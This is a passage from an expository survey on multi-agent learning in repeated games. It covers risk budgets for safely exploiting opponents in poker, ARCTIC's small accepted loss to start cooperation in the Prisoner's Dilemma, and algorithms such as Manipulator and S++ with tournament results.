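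The safety proof relies on two facts. First, the budget never becomes negative, because a k-safe strategy can reduce it by at most k. Second, the opponent chooses its action without seeing the agent's draw, so the agent's actual payoff equals u(σ, a) on average. Adding up the budget updates over T rounds then gives an expected total payoff of vT plus the expected final budget, which is at least vT. The proof holds for any T, even if the agent's model of the opponent is inaccurate or the opponent changes its behavior. The guarantee covers only the expected total, so bad luck can still leave the actual total below vT.

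An agent willing to accept a small expected loss can start with a positive budget and exploit predictable opponents even in games without gifts. In ordinary matching pennies, suppose it starts with a budget of 0.1 and correctly predicts that the opponent will always play Heads. If it risks the whole budget each round, the budget doubles every time and reaches 1.6 after four rounds, enough to play Heads with certainty. But if the opponent plays Heads only 60% of the time, the first Tails would reduce the budget to zero. Risking a fifth of the budget each round instead would typically increase it from 0.1 to 1 in about 114 rounds.

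The learner in *Best of Both Worlds* instead limits its losses to a constant by combining maximin play with a regret-minimizing algorithm. A starting budget can also allow for losses from an agent's first attempts at cooperation.

### Past winnings in simplified poker

In poker, the agent doesn't see what its opponent would have done in situations that never arose. Jeary and Turrini's version of the method assumes that the opponent would have played a best response in all of them. This assumption can only understate the agent's expected winnings, so the guarantee still holds. Their version also needs the opponent's cards to be visible at the end of each hand.

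An exact equilibrium strategy is usually unavailable in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the security value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent already has, and the same proof guarantees this lower value. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a related standard called adaptation safety, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the agent more vulnerable.

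Jeary and Turrini tested three rules adapted from Ganzfried and Sandholm's in extended versions of Kuhn poker. In this game, each player puts £1 in the pot and receives one card, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. The agent moved first, which is a disadvantage, and played 1,000 hands in each of 40,000 repetitions. These are its average winnings per hand in a version with four bet sizes, starting from a strategy very close to equilibrium:

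| Agent's method | Random opponent | Opponent random for 100 hands, then playing a best response | Near-equilibrium opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 0.239 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Full best response near the end | 0.321 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Full best response whenever the budget covers it | 0.445 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Risk up to the budget in every hand | 0.583 | 0.002 | −0.056 |

The guaranteed floor was −0.056. Risking up to the budget in every hand more than doubled the agent's winnings against the random opponent and did not measurably reduce them against the near-equilibrium one. Waiting until the end did worse than the fixed strategy against the opponent that changed its behaviour, probably because that opponent had stopped making mistakes by then.

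Past winnings can't make up for a poor starting strategy. When Jeary and Turrini started from a strategy designed for a single bet size, the floor fell to −0.297. Risking the budget then improved the result against the changing opponent from −0.223 to −0.155, still much worse than the better starting strategy achieved without taking any risks. But when the floor is lower, more of the opponent's play counts as winnings, so the agent can take bigger risks. In a six-card version, a strategy adapted from a three-card game earned 0.481 a hand against the random opponent, while the near-equilibrium strategy earned 0.270.

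### Checking the worst case before playing

Li and Huang limit the expected loss in each hand, and their agent checks every new strategy against that limit before using it. The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It ignores any difference from equilibrium play until a statistical test shows that an action's frequency differs from its equilibrium frequency by more than ten percentage points. The test stays valid however often the agent looks at the data.

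The agent then builds a cautious model, using the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence, and computes restricted responses at different values of p. For each response, it searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply, which gives the exact worst-case loss. It plays a response only if this loss is within the limit, so a bad model can reduce the agent's gains but can't push its worst-case loss past the limit.

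In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang set the limit at 0.15 chips a hand and tested the agent against 24 scripted opponents. In the last fifth of 800 hands, it earned 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play. A cruder method, which played a full best response only after a profit was proven, gained 0.034. An agent with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169.

Another agent played the best response to the same model half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise, without checking the resulting strategy against the limit. It gained 0.227 chips a hand, slightly more than the checked agent, but its worst-case loss was 2.04 chips a hand, almost fourteen times the limit. One opponent tried to trap the agents by playing badly at first and then switching to a best response. This cost the checked agent 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a limit.

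Small deviations spread over many decisions were hard to confirm. Of twelve opponents that deviated this way, the agent acted against only one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. The limit also applies to each hand separately, so it permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas a budget of past winnings limits the total loss. The exact check is practical only in small games. Leduc hold'em has 288 distinct decision situations, while full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points.

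### Learning what an opponent hides

A poker player who folds doesn't show their cards. If an agent estimates its opponent's behaviour only from the hands where it saw the opponent's cards, it will conclude that the opponent never folds, no matter how many hands they play. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows how to collect the missing information within a limit on worst-case loss.

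The agent sometimes plays so that both players show their cards whenever the opponent doesn't fold. It knows how often each card is dealt, so it can subtract the hands it sees to work out how many hands of each kind the opponent folded. Suppose about 500 of the opponent's 1,000 hands should be weak. If the opponent calls a bet and shows weak cards 100 times, it must have folded about 400 weak hands, or 80%.

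Probing like this can cause losses. Guo defines safe observation capacity as the most the agent can steer play towards a chosen situation without exceeding its permitted loss. A larger permitted loss increases this capacity, but with diminishing returns. If the agent's normal strategy never reaches the situation, halving a small permitted loss doubles the number of hands the agent needs. Halving the error in its estimate takes about four times as many hands. The safe strategies form a convex set, so the agent can mix several safe probes and remain within the limit.

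Guo tested this in a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, with a million hands and a permitted loss of 0.5 chips a hand. One opponent folded too often in the last round. Given only the opponent's visible actions as evidence, an agent could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips a hand over its normal strategy. Random probing raised this to 0.588, and probing the situations where the opponent's behaviour looked unusual raised it to 0.692. With a permitted loss of 0.1, the guaranteed gains were 0.174 without probing and 0.271 with targeted probing.

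Guo created an opponent that folded with the wrong cards but as often overall as an equilibrium player, so its visible actions did not reveal the mistake. A fixed programme of probes detected the opponent in all 30 simulations and raised no false alarms in 30 controls. The limit on worst-case loss holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume that the opponent keeps playing the same way throughout, which is a strong assumption over a million hands.

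### Learning an unknown game

In all these methods, the agent knows the payoffs. *BL-WoLF* ("bounded loss, win or learn fast") studies zero-sum games in which only the learner's opponent knows the payoffs. It evaluates learning by the learner's total losses rather than by the number of rounds, since learning quickly may require heavy losses early on, while learning slowly may mean small losses that continue for a long time.

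Suppose that one of ten actions never loses, while the opponent can make each of the other nine lose 1. The learner can keep playing one action until it loses, then discard it and try another. Its total loss is at most 9, however long the game lasts. The opponent can delay this process by not inflicting a loss, but the learner loses nothing during the delay. If payoffs vary randomly, a single loss no longer shows that an action is bad, so the learner needs repeated observations before discarding it.

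### Predictions and safety outside zero-sum games

In a game like Chicken, an opponent may be unable to hurt the agent without also hurting itself. Planning for the worst case can then be too cautious, but relying on the opponent's self-interest can be dangerous. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) proposes a compromise called Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS).

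RSRS has two parameters. The first is the agent's confidence in its prediction. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with this probability, and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. The second is a safety margin, which limits how far the agent's worst-case payoff may fall below its security value.

Suppose an agent in Chicken predicts that the other player will yield. With a safety margin of 0.05, the agent can dare at most 20% of the time. This earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the prediction is right, and 0.2 instead of 0.25 if the other player dares. The risk is therefore worth taking if the agent's confidence in its prediction is above one third. With a margin of 0.25, the agent can dare in every round. RSRS then recommends doing so at any level of confidence, because a self-interested opponent would respond by yielding. An agent that bullies its opponent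 in this way earns nothing against another agent that does the same.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) defines an equilibrium in which each player assumes that the other will play its equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − ε, and may do anything, including the worst possible thing, with probability ε. When ε is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when ε is 1, each player uses a maximin strategy. Unlike a restricted Nash response, it needs no separate model of the opponent, because each player predicts the other's behaviour from the equilibrium itself.

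Here ε describes the player's doubt but does not limit its loss. In the equilibrium of Chicken where the row player dares and the column player yields, the row player does better by daring as long as ε is below 2/3. It therefore dares even at ε = 0.5, although daring guarantees only 0, which is 0.25 below its security value.

### When one decision has lasting effects

Conservative exploration in reinforcement learning uses a more demanding floor, a set share of what the agent's baseline policy would have earned so far. The agent can build up a risk budget by following the baseline. If the baseline earns 1 a day and the permitted shortfall is 10%, an agent that follows it for 50 days can earn nothing for the next five, because its total of 50 is still above the required 49.5 (90% of 55). Since the agent doesn't know in advance what a new policy will earn, it has to rely on cautious estimates.

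In a setting with changing states, returning to the baseline policy doesn't immediately restore the baseline's rewards. For example, a delivery robot that normally earns 1 a minute might try a shortcut. If the shortcut wasted only one minute, nine minutes of earlier normal work would cover it under the 10% rule. If the robot gets stuck for 20 minutes, it needs 180 minutes of earlier work. If it could be stuck permanently, no amount of earlier work would be enough. The robot must therefore consider where a new policy might lead and how long recovery would take.

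A partner's memory can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's baseline in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate, and its partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever, whatever the agent does. After 100 rounds of cooperation, the agent defects once as an experiment. It earns 1 in that round, but at most 0.25 in each later round. Its average never falls below the security value, but 19 rounds later its total is more than 10% below what steady cooperation would have earned.

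## Starting cooperation with a small accepted loss

An agent that risks only its past winnings has nothing to risk until its partner makes a generous move. If the partner is equally careful, neither ever makes one. Roman and colleagues studied agents that break this deadlock by accepting a small expected loss at the start. They call their method Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation (ARCTIC), where "risk capital" means the risk budget.

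### Why perfect safety rules out the first move

Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability a in a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its partner with probability b. The agent's expected payoff is

1/4 + (3b − a)/4

The partner's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by up to 3/4, and the agent's own cooperation lowers it by up to 1/4. If the agent cooperates with probability a in the first round and the partner always defects, the agent falls a/4 below its security value and can never make up the loss. An agent that is ε-safe over the whole game can therefore cooperate with probability at most 4ε in the first round. If ε is zero, it must defect, so it can't do as well as possible with a partner who waits for it to cooperate first. In a long game, an ε even slightly above zero makes this conflict between safety and cooperation much smaller.

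### Beliefs that depend on the agent's own strategy

ARCTIC relies on what Roman and colleagues call a policy-conditioned belief, a function that takes any strategy the agent might play and gives the strategy it should expect from its opponent. The function is a way to describe very different opponents in the same terms. For an opponent with fixed habits, for example, it gives the same answer whatever the agent plays. The players still move simultaneously, so the opponent doesn't see the agent's move in advance.

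Under the adversarial belief, the opponent always chooses the strategy that hurts the agent most, so the agent's best response is the maximin strategy. Under the cooperative belief, the partner will cooperate more in later rounds if the agent now cooperates with a probability of at least some threshold x, and less otherwise. This partner resembles tit-for-tat, but it reacts to the agent's intended probability of cooperating instead of the agent's actual move.

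ARCTIC combines the two:

belief = (1 − ε) × adversarial belief + ε × cooperative belief

This is a convex combination, meaning a weighted average, of two opponent strategies. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any best response to it is ε-safe. To prove this, let w be a strategy's expected payoff against the adversarial reply and c its expected payoff against the cooperative reply. Under the combined belief, the strategy is worth

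m = (1 − ε)w + εc

The maximin strategy earns at least the security value v against any reply, so its m is at least v. A best response maximizes m, so its m is also at least v. Its m exceeds its worst-case payoff w by ε(c − w), which is at most ε, so w is at least v − ε.

The guarantee holds however optimistic the cooperative belief is, because the proof uses no property of that belief. If the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs is K instead of 1, the best response is Kε-safe.

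### How a small budget grows

Suppose the agent accepts an expected loss of 0.01 over the whole game. Its partner defects in the first round and afterwards cooperates with whatever probability the agent used in the round before. The agent spends as much of its budget as it can in every round. Since cooperating with probability a risks a/4, it cooperates with a probability of four times its budget, or with certainty once the budget reaches 0.25:

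| Round | Budget before | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 4% | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 12% | 0% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 12% | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 36% | 0% | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 36% | +0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8% | 100% | +0.73 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | +0.50 |

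The partner's reply is worth three times what the agent gave up by cooperating, so the budget triples every two rounds. From round 10 on, both players always cooperate. Over 100 rounds the agent's expected total is about 71.1, compared with 74.25 for cooperating from the start and 25 for never taking a risk. Against a permanent defector, the agent would lose 0.01 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

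A smaller budget only delays cooperation. With a budget of 0.001, the agent cooperates with 97% probability in round 11. The length of the game matters more. If the game in the table ended after six rounds, the agent would earn 1.76, compared with 1.5 from steady defection and 3.75 from steady cooperation.

### Proposition 5 and its growth factor

Roman and colleagues generalize this result in their Proposition 5. They assume that defection is a safe strategy and that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. They also assume that, for some constant d, the agent's expected payoff in each round is at most v plus d times its probability of cooperating in the previous round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, d is 3/4.

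Let P be the payoff from mutual defection and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector, so that P − S is the cost of an unanswered cooperative move, here 1/4. The proof defines C = d/(P − S) and shows that the most an ε-safe agent can cooperate in one round is at most its limit in the previous round plus C times its limit in the round before that. Limits that follow this pattern grow by at most a constant factor Φ per round, where Φ² = Φ + C. This gives

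Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2

If C is 1, Φ is the golden ratio. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C is 3 and Φ is about 2.30.

Let V be the highest total payoff that any agent could earn with the cooperative partner over T rounds, and let I be the number of rounds before εΦᵗ reaches 1 (or T, if that is smaller). According to the proposition, an ε-safe agent's total must fall short of V by at least

(I/T)·V − dε(Φ^(I+1) − 1)/(Φ − 1)

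Φ is therefore an upper limit on how fast cooperation can grow. Roman and colleagues add that some ε-safe agent reaches the bound exactly if its payoff in each round equals v plus d times its previous probability of cooperating. The agent in the table doesn't meet this condition, because the formula leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating in the current round. Its cooperation grows on average by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per round.

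No ε-safe agent can sustain faster growth with this partner. Suppose the partner copies the agent until round t − 1 and then defects for good. Let A(t) be the sum of the agent's cooperation probabilities up to round t. The agent has then lost A(t)/4 by cooperating and gained 3A(t − 2)/4 from the partner's cooperation. To remain ε-safe, it needs A(t)/4 to be at most ε + 3A(t − 2)/4. Its total cooperation can therefore at most triple every two rounds, apart from a small constant.

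The proof also wrongly limits first-round cooperation to ε, when a budget of ε allows ε/(P − S), or 4ε in this game. With a budget of 0.01, the published limits for rounds 1, 3 and 5 are 1%, 5.3% and 28%, but the agent in the table safely cooperates 4%, 12% and 36% of the time. Starting from ε/(P − S) corrects the error. The final formula also leaves out the security value the agent earns while cooperation builds up.

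These errors affect the numbers but not the main conclusion that the payoff lost by starting cautiously stops growing once cooperation is established. In the example, the agent earns 3.2 less in total than it would under steady cooperation, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000.

### The ARCTIC algorithm

ARCTIC normally starts with ε = 0. In each round, it forms the combined belief, plays a best response to it and updates the budget:

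new ε = min(ε + expected payoff − v, 1)

This is Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule of risking expected winnings, but with the cooperative belief instead of a model of the opponent's mistakes. ARCTIC also caps the budget at 1. Mutual cooperation adds 0.5 to the budget each round, so an agent without a cap would have about 50 after 100 rounds. A partner who then started defecting could exploit it for about 200 rounds, compared with four under the cap.

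ARCTIC may use less than its whole budget. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it either defects or cooperates with probability x, because cooperating with a higher probability loses more and gains nothing extra under the cooperative belief. It cooperates when the immediate loss, x/4, is no more than the expected value of the partner's later cooperation. If the partner would switch from never cooperating to always cooperating, that value is ε × 3/4 × G, where G is the total weight on future rounds. Roman and colleagues discount each round by a factor of 0.9, which makes G about 9 when many rounds remain.

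By this calculation, a budget of 0.02 is enough to justify cooperating half the time, but that risks 0.125 in a single round, about six times the budget. The safety proof assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and the discounted payoffs of the whole game can add up to 10, so a weight of 0.02 guarantees only that the loss stays below 0.2. The excess loss can't accumulate because the agent has to recover the deficit before it cooperates again, so its total loss never exceeds its starting budget by more than x/4. Dividing the weight by 10 would restore the original guarantee, because the agent would then wait for a budget of about 0.19 before risking 0.125.

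### Simulated games

Roman and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They averaged the results over 200 runs and added 5% random noise to the players' actions.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent's cooperation reached the threshold within the first few rounds. Its budget reached the cap after about 40 rounds with the lowest threshold and about 5 with the highest. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, which immediately adds 0.75 to the agent's budget, so the agent doesn't need to accept a loss to start cooperating. Against a permanent defector, the agent cooperated less than 10% of the time and its budget never exceeded 0.4.

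Two ARCTIC agents did much worse together, taking about 90 of the 100 rounds to reach the threshold. Both start with a budget of zero, so both defect, which leaves their budgets at zero. They would have defected forever without the random noise that occasionally makes one of them cooperate.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Roman and colleagues also trained neural networks to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the other earns 3/4. The security value is again 0.25, but a player who expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect.

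To teach an agent the cooperative belief, the researchers trained it in an environment where the belief was true. As long as the agent cooperated enough, its training partner was rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs, and otherwise only for its own. The ARCTIC network's only input was its current budget. The table shows average total payoffs over 100 rounds, with ARCTIC's first. The trusting agent learned the cooperative belief without the adversarial one, and the standard agent learned neither:

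| Partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, starting budget 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, starting budget 1 | Stag Hunt, starting budget 0 | Stag Hunt, starting budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 24.82, 25.56 | 24.64, 26.06 | 24.85, 25.31 | 24.60, 25.82 |
| Standard agent | 24.83, 25.54 | 24.65, 26.05 | 94.31, 78.61 | 95.19, 81.92 |
| Trusting agent | 57.84, 46.72 | 56.23, 50.46 | 93.52, 78.17 | 94.56, 82.03 |
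| Another ARCTIC agent | 34.12, 34.12 | 45.35, 45.35 | 27.02, 27.02 | 73.36, 73.36 |

ARCTIC lost very little to adversaries. With a starting budget of zero, the guarantee allows no expected loss, so the loss of 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma slightly breached it. A trained network only approximates the best response. With a starting budget of 1, the loss of 0.36 was well within the limit.

The protection helped most in Stag Hunt, where the standard agent earned only 0.13 against the adversary. But two standard agents earned 99.53 each in that game, while two ARCTIC agents with a starting budget of 0 earned 27.02. Increasing the starting budget to 1 raised their earnings to 73.36 and added only 0.25 to the loss against the adversary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change let two ARCTIC agents capture 41% of the available gains, up from 18%.

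ARCTIC also took advantage of the trusting agent. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma imply that ARCTIC cooperated in about 49% of rounds and the trusting agent in about 60%. Roman and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.5, so ARCTIC cooperated about as much as it required.

### When two equally cautious agents meet

Two cautious agents can do well together if each accepts a small loss at the start and can observe the other's probability of cooperating. Suppose both begin with a budget of 0.01 and use all of it. Each cooperates with a probability of 4%, losing 0.01 by doing so and gaining 0.03 from the other's cooperation. Their budgets triple each round, and both always cooperate from round 4.

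But a player usually sees only the other's actual moves. With these budgets, there is a 92% chance that neither agent cooperates in the first round. Both budgets then drop to zero and the agents defect forever. Using the budget more slowly doesn't help much, because each agent's chance of ever making an unprompted cooperative move is still at most 4%.

The same problem arises with a tit-for-tat player that opens by defecting. It copies the agent's actual move, so 96% of the time it never sees cooperation to copy. The growth in the earlier table therefore depends on a partner who can respond to small probabilities. Such a partner is more realistic when cooperation is a matter of degree, for example when two traders decide how much credit to give each other. A partner can see a 4% contribution, but it can't recognize a 4% chance of cooperating from a single move.

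If only actual moves are visible, the agent can start with a budget of 0.25, enough to cooperate once with certainty. Two such agents cooperate from the first round. With the suspicious tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation begins in round 4. Against a permanent defector, the agent loses 0.25 in total, or 1% of what it could have guaranteed itself over 100 rounds. The loss needed to start cooperation is still small in a long game, but it can't be made arbitrarily small.

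### What the guarantee needs

A partner may also ignore anything short of full cooperation. In discussing Proposition 5, Roman and colleagues set the cooperative partner's threshold at x = 1. A budget of 0.01 lets the agent cooperate with 4% probability, and this partner won't respond even if it can see that probability. The agent again needs a budget of 0.25 to get started. Proposition 5 remains valid as an upper limit, but it doesn't ensure that cooperation will grow.

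The agent also needs an accurate security value. Suppose the designer believes the value is 0.20 when it is really 0.25. Against a permanent defector, the agent will add 0.05 to its budget every round for winnings it has not made, and by risking them it could lose about 5 over 100 rounds. If the designer believes the value is 0.30, the agent's budget will shrink even when it defects, and it may never begin to cooperate.

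In a small matrix game, the security value is easy to calculate and everyone can tell which action is cooperative. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true in larger environments. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the partner judges whether the agent is cooperating by comparing its own rewards with the security value. In a more complex setting, the partner's rewards might be high for reasons unrelated to the agent. If there are several ways to cooperate, the agent and its partner also have to settle on the same one.

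The theory doesn't cover every game in which cooperation is risky. Roman and colleagues define a social dilemma partly by the condition that mutual cooperation gives a higher total payoff than one player cooperating while the other defects. Chicken doesn't meet this condition, because two players who yield earn a total of 1, while one who yields and one who dares earn a total of 1.25. Yielding is also the safe action in Chicken, so an agent needs a risk budget to dare.

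The guarantee covers the agent's minimum payoff but not its share of the gains from cooperation. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* addresses this by having the agent punish partners who try to take too much.

### Later work

There seems to have been little direct follow-up to ARCTIC and no published correction of Proposition 5. More recent research on regret also examines the lasting effects of early moves. Liu and colleagues point out that a change in the first round can affect an opponent's behaviour long afterwards, even if every player has a limited memory, because each reaction becomes part of what the players react to next.

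*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) removes the risk of cooperating first by adding a mediator. Each player chooses an action and decides whether to delegate it to the mediator. If at least two players delegate, the mediator may change their actions to increase their total payoff, but only if none of them ends up worse off than under the actions they chose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players choose to defect but delegate, the mediator has them both cooperate.

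With two players, delegating is never worse than acting alone, so neither player has to accept even a small loss. McAleer and colleagues tested the mediator in Cleanup, a game where two agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Reinforcement-learning agents learned to delegate every time. When the mediator instead used delegating agents to punish those that had not delegated, the agents never learned to delegate.

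The mediator must be able to act for both players, and its guarantee is only as reliable as its information about their preferences. In a simulated restaurant-booking platform, a mediator that knew only part of the customers' preferences still produced better results than having no mediator. It also outperformed a central planner who assigned everyone a table, because customers could decline to delegate. With more than two players, however, refusing to delegate is sometimes the better choice.

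## Adapting to different partners, and why no learner suits them all

ARCTIC prepares for an adversary and for a partner who returns cooperation, but real partners vary more than that. An agent usually has to find out what kind of partner it has during the game.

### Three criteria for a learner

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, set three criteria for such a learner, each with a small tolerance ε:

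- Targeted optimality: against any member of a chosen class of opponents, the learner's average payoff is within ε of what the best response to that opponent would earn.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the learner earns within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on.
- Safety: against any opponent, the learner earns within ε of its security value.

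Targeted optimality covers only a chosen class of opponents because some opponents are impossible to predict. If an opponent's behaviour can depend in any way on the full history of play, past observations don't help predict its next move, since each full history occurs only once. Powers and Shoham chose opponents that react only to the last k rounds, a class that includes tit-for-tat.

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) strengthened the compatibility requirement in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*. They require two copies of a learner to reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test, although it is the only equilibrium of a single round.

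They also compare the learner only with what it could still achieve after an initial exploration period, because some opponents never forgive an early move. With payoffs between 0 and 1, exploring for τ rounds can lose up to τ in total payoff, and the proof for their simplest algorithm allows a further 2τ/ε rounds for the average to recover. If τ is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, that is two million rounds. The safety criterion therefore applies to the long-run average and is much weaker than a conservative guarantee, which limits the loss at every moment.

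A safe learner can also be bullied. Suppose a learner in Chicken must average at least 0.24 against any opponent. If the opponent always dares, the learner earns 0.25 when it yields and 0 when it dares. It can therefore dare in at most 4% of rounds, and the bully earns at least 0.96. Two safe learners can't be best responses to each other, because each would have to earn at least 0.96 and the two payoffs in Chicken never add up to more than 1.25. Powers and colleagues accept this conflict and keep the safety criterion.

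### Manipulator

Powers and Shoham's algorithm, Manipulator, begins as a leader. It picks an outcome that gives the opponent more than its security value, then plays its part in that outcome. If the opponent deviates, Manipulator holds it to its security value until the opponent returns to the outcome. This strategy is called Godfather because it backs an offer with a threat.

While leading, Manipulator occasionally tries each of its other actions and records how the opponent responds after every possible sequence of k rounds. If the records fit an opponent with a short memory, Manipulator calculates the best response and switches to it. If they don't fit, it continues to lead if leading has earned its target payoff, and otherwise plays its learned best response. Throughout the rest of the game, a safety rule switches Manipulator to maximin play whenever its average payoff falls below the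 security value by more than a set margin.

The offer need not be fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the leader cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates, and always defects after the opponent defects. An opponent who always cooperates then earns 0.75p, while one who always defects earns 0.25. If p is above one third, always cooperating earns more than always defecting, and more than defecting once and then returning to cooperation. By choosing p just above one third, the leader can take nearly all the gains from cooperation and still satisfy the safety criterion.

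Learning is slower when opponents have longer memories. With two actions for each player, there are 4 possible histories of one round and more than a million of ten rounds. Learning is also slower when opponents rarely react. Powers and Shoham describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that always defects after the agent defects. If the agent cooperated and the opponent defected, the opponent cooperates in the next round with a small probability. Once both have cooperated, the opponent keeps cooperating as long as the agent does. If that probability is 1%, the agent must cooperate for about 100 rounds to get a response, losing about 25 in payoff, and until then it can't tell this opponent from one that always defects.

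Powers and Shoham tested Manipulator in a wide range of games, each lasting 200,000 rounds, and compared payoffs over the last 20,000. It earned more against a copy of itself than any other algorithm did, and came first in nearly every type of game. It did less well in games like matching pennies, where the players can't gain by cooperating. Godfather on its own did better than Manipulator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game similar to Chicken, because it didn't confuse opponents by exploring and waited longer for them to give in. The same behavior hurt it in games where it needed to adapt.

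Powers and colleagues later developed a version called PCM(A). According to *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, it was the first known algorithm to meet all three criteria against opponents with limited memory in every repeated game. For two-player games, Powers and colleagues added an opening phase of Godfather, which raised the algorithm's payoffs against opponents outside the target class.

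### Learning by aspiration

Manipulator needs to know both players' payoffs and see the opponent's actions. Crandall and Goodrich study a learner that sees only its own actions and payoffs. The learner keeps an aspiration level α, the payoff it is currently willing to accept. If its last payoff r was at least α, it repeats the same action, and otherwise it chooses an action at random. It then updates the level:

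new α = λα + (1 − λ)r

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the level change more slowly. Economists call this approach satisficing, because the learner looks for a payoff that is good enough rather than the best one.

Suppose two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma and both start with an aspiration level of 1. No outcome satisfies both of them, so at least one keeps choosing at random, and their levels tend to fall. Once both levels are between 0.25 and 0.75, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. If they then happen to cooperate in the same round, they keep cooperating forever. Neither needs to know which action is cooperative, or even that another player exists. But if both start at 0.2, mutual defection also satisfies them, and they may keep defecting.

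An opponent can exploit falling aspirations. For example, suppose action A always yields 0.5, while the opponent chooses whether action B yields 0.4 or 0. If the learner gets 0 from B several times in a row, its aspiration level may drop below 0.4. The opponent can then make B yield 0.4 every time, and the learner will repeat B forever even though A guarantees more.

Crandall and Goodrich's improved version, SALT, occasionally shifts its aspiration level and learns which shifts lead to high payoffs. They prove that it is secure in every matrix game, and find that two copies reach nearly Pareto efficient outcomes in most games. Their definition of security counts only what the learner can guarantee by repeating a single action. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, that guarantee is −1, the worst payoff in the game, whereas randomizing guarantees an average of 0.

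### Choosing among strategies with S++

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) presents S++, an algorithm that applies satisficing to whole strategies, called experts. Some experts are leaders, which aim for a particular outcome and punish opponents who profit by departing from it. Others are followers, which learn a best response, play maximin or go along with an outcome the opponent may want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Crandall's method generates four leaders and eight followers.

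S++ calculates the highest payoff that each expert could achieve and rules out those that can't reach its aspiration level. It chooses one of the rest by a satisficing rule, follows it for m rounds and earns an average of R in them. It then updates the level:

new α = λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

Ruling out experts keeps S++ from accepting a low payoff too early. For example, while its aspiration level in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.6, it won't try an expert that aims for mutual defection.

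Crandall judges S++ by its disappointment, the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start. Like policy regret, this measure accounts for the opponent's reactions, but the experts can be learning algorithms. A learner that could guarantee no disappointment would meet all three of Powers and Shoham's criteria if its experts included one suited to each criterion.

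Crandall proves that no learner can guarantee this. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate for 100 rounds while checking whether the agent's moves match a secret sequence, then cooperate forever if they match and defect forever if they don't. An expert that plays the sequence and then always defects would earn almost 1 a round in a long game. A learner that doesn't know the sequence has only one attempt at guessing it from about 10³⁰ possibilities, so it will almost certainly end up with 0.25. Crandall therefore aims for low disappointment against algorithms that an agent is likely to meet.

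### A tournament of 25 algorithms

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared S++ with 24 other algorithms. The games covered all 144 ways in which two players with two actions each can strictly rank the four outcomes. They lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms by six measures, including average payoff, worst result against any opponent and survival in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread. These are some of the results across all measures and game lengths:

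| Algorithm | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 8 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 20 |
| Fictitious play | 8.1 | 16 |
| Generalized tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 23 |
| Exp3 (minimizes regret) | 17.2 | 25 |
| WMA (minimizes regret) | 19.2 | 23 |
| Random play | 24.4 | 25 |

WMA, a close relative of Hedge, ranked low, which shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring its opponents' reactions. Tit-for-tat did well in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not across the full range of games.

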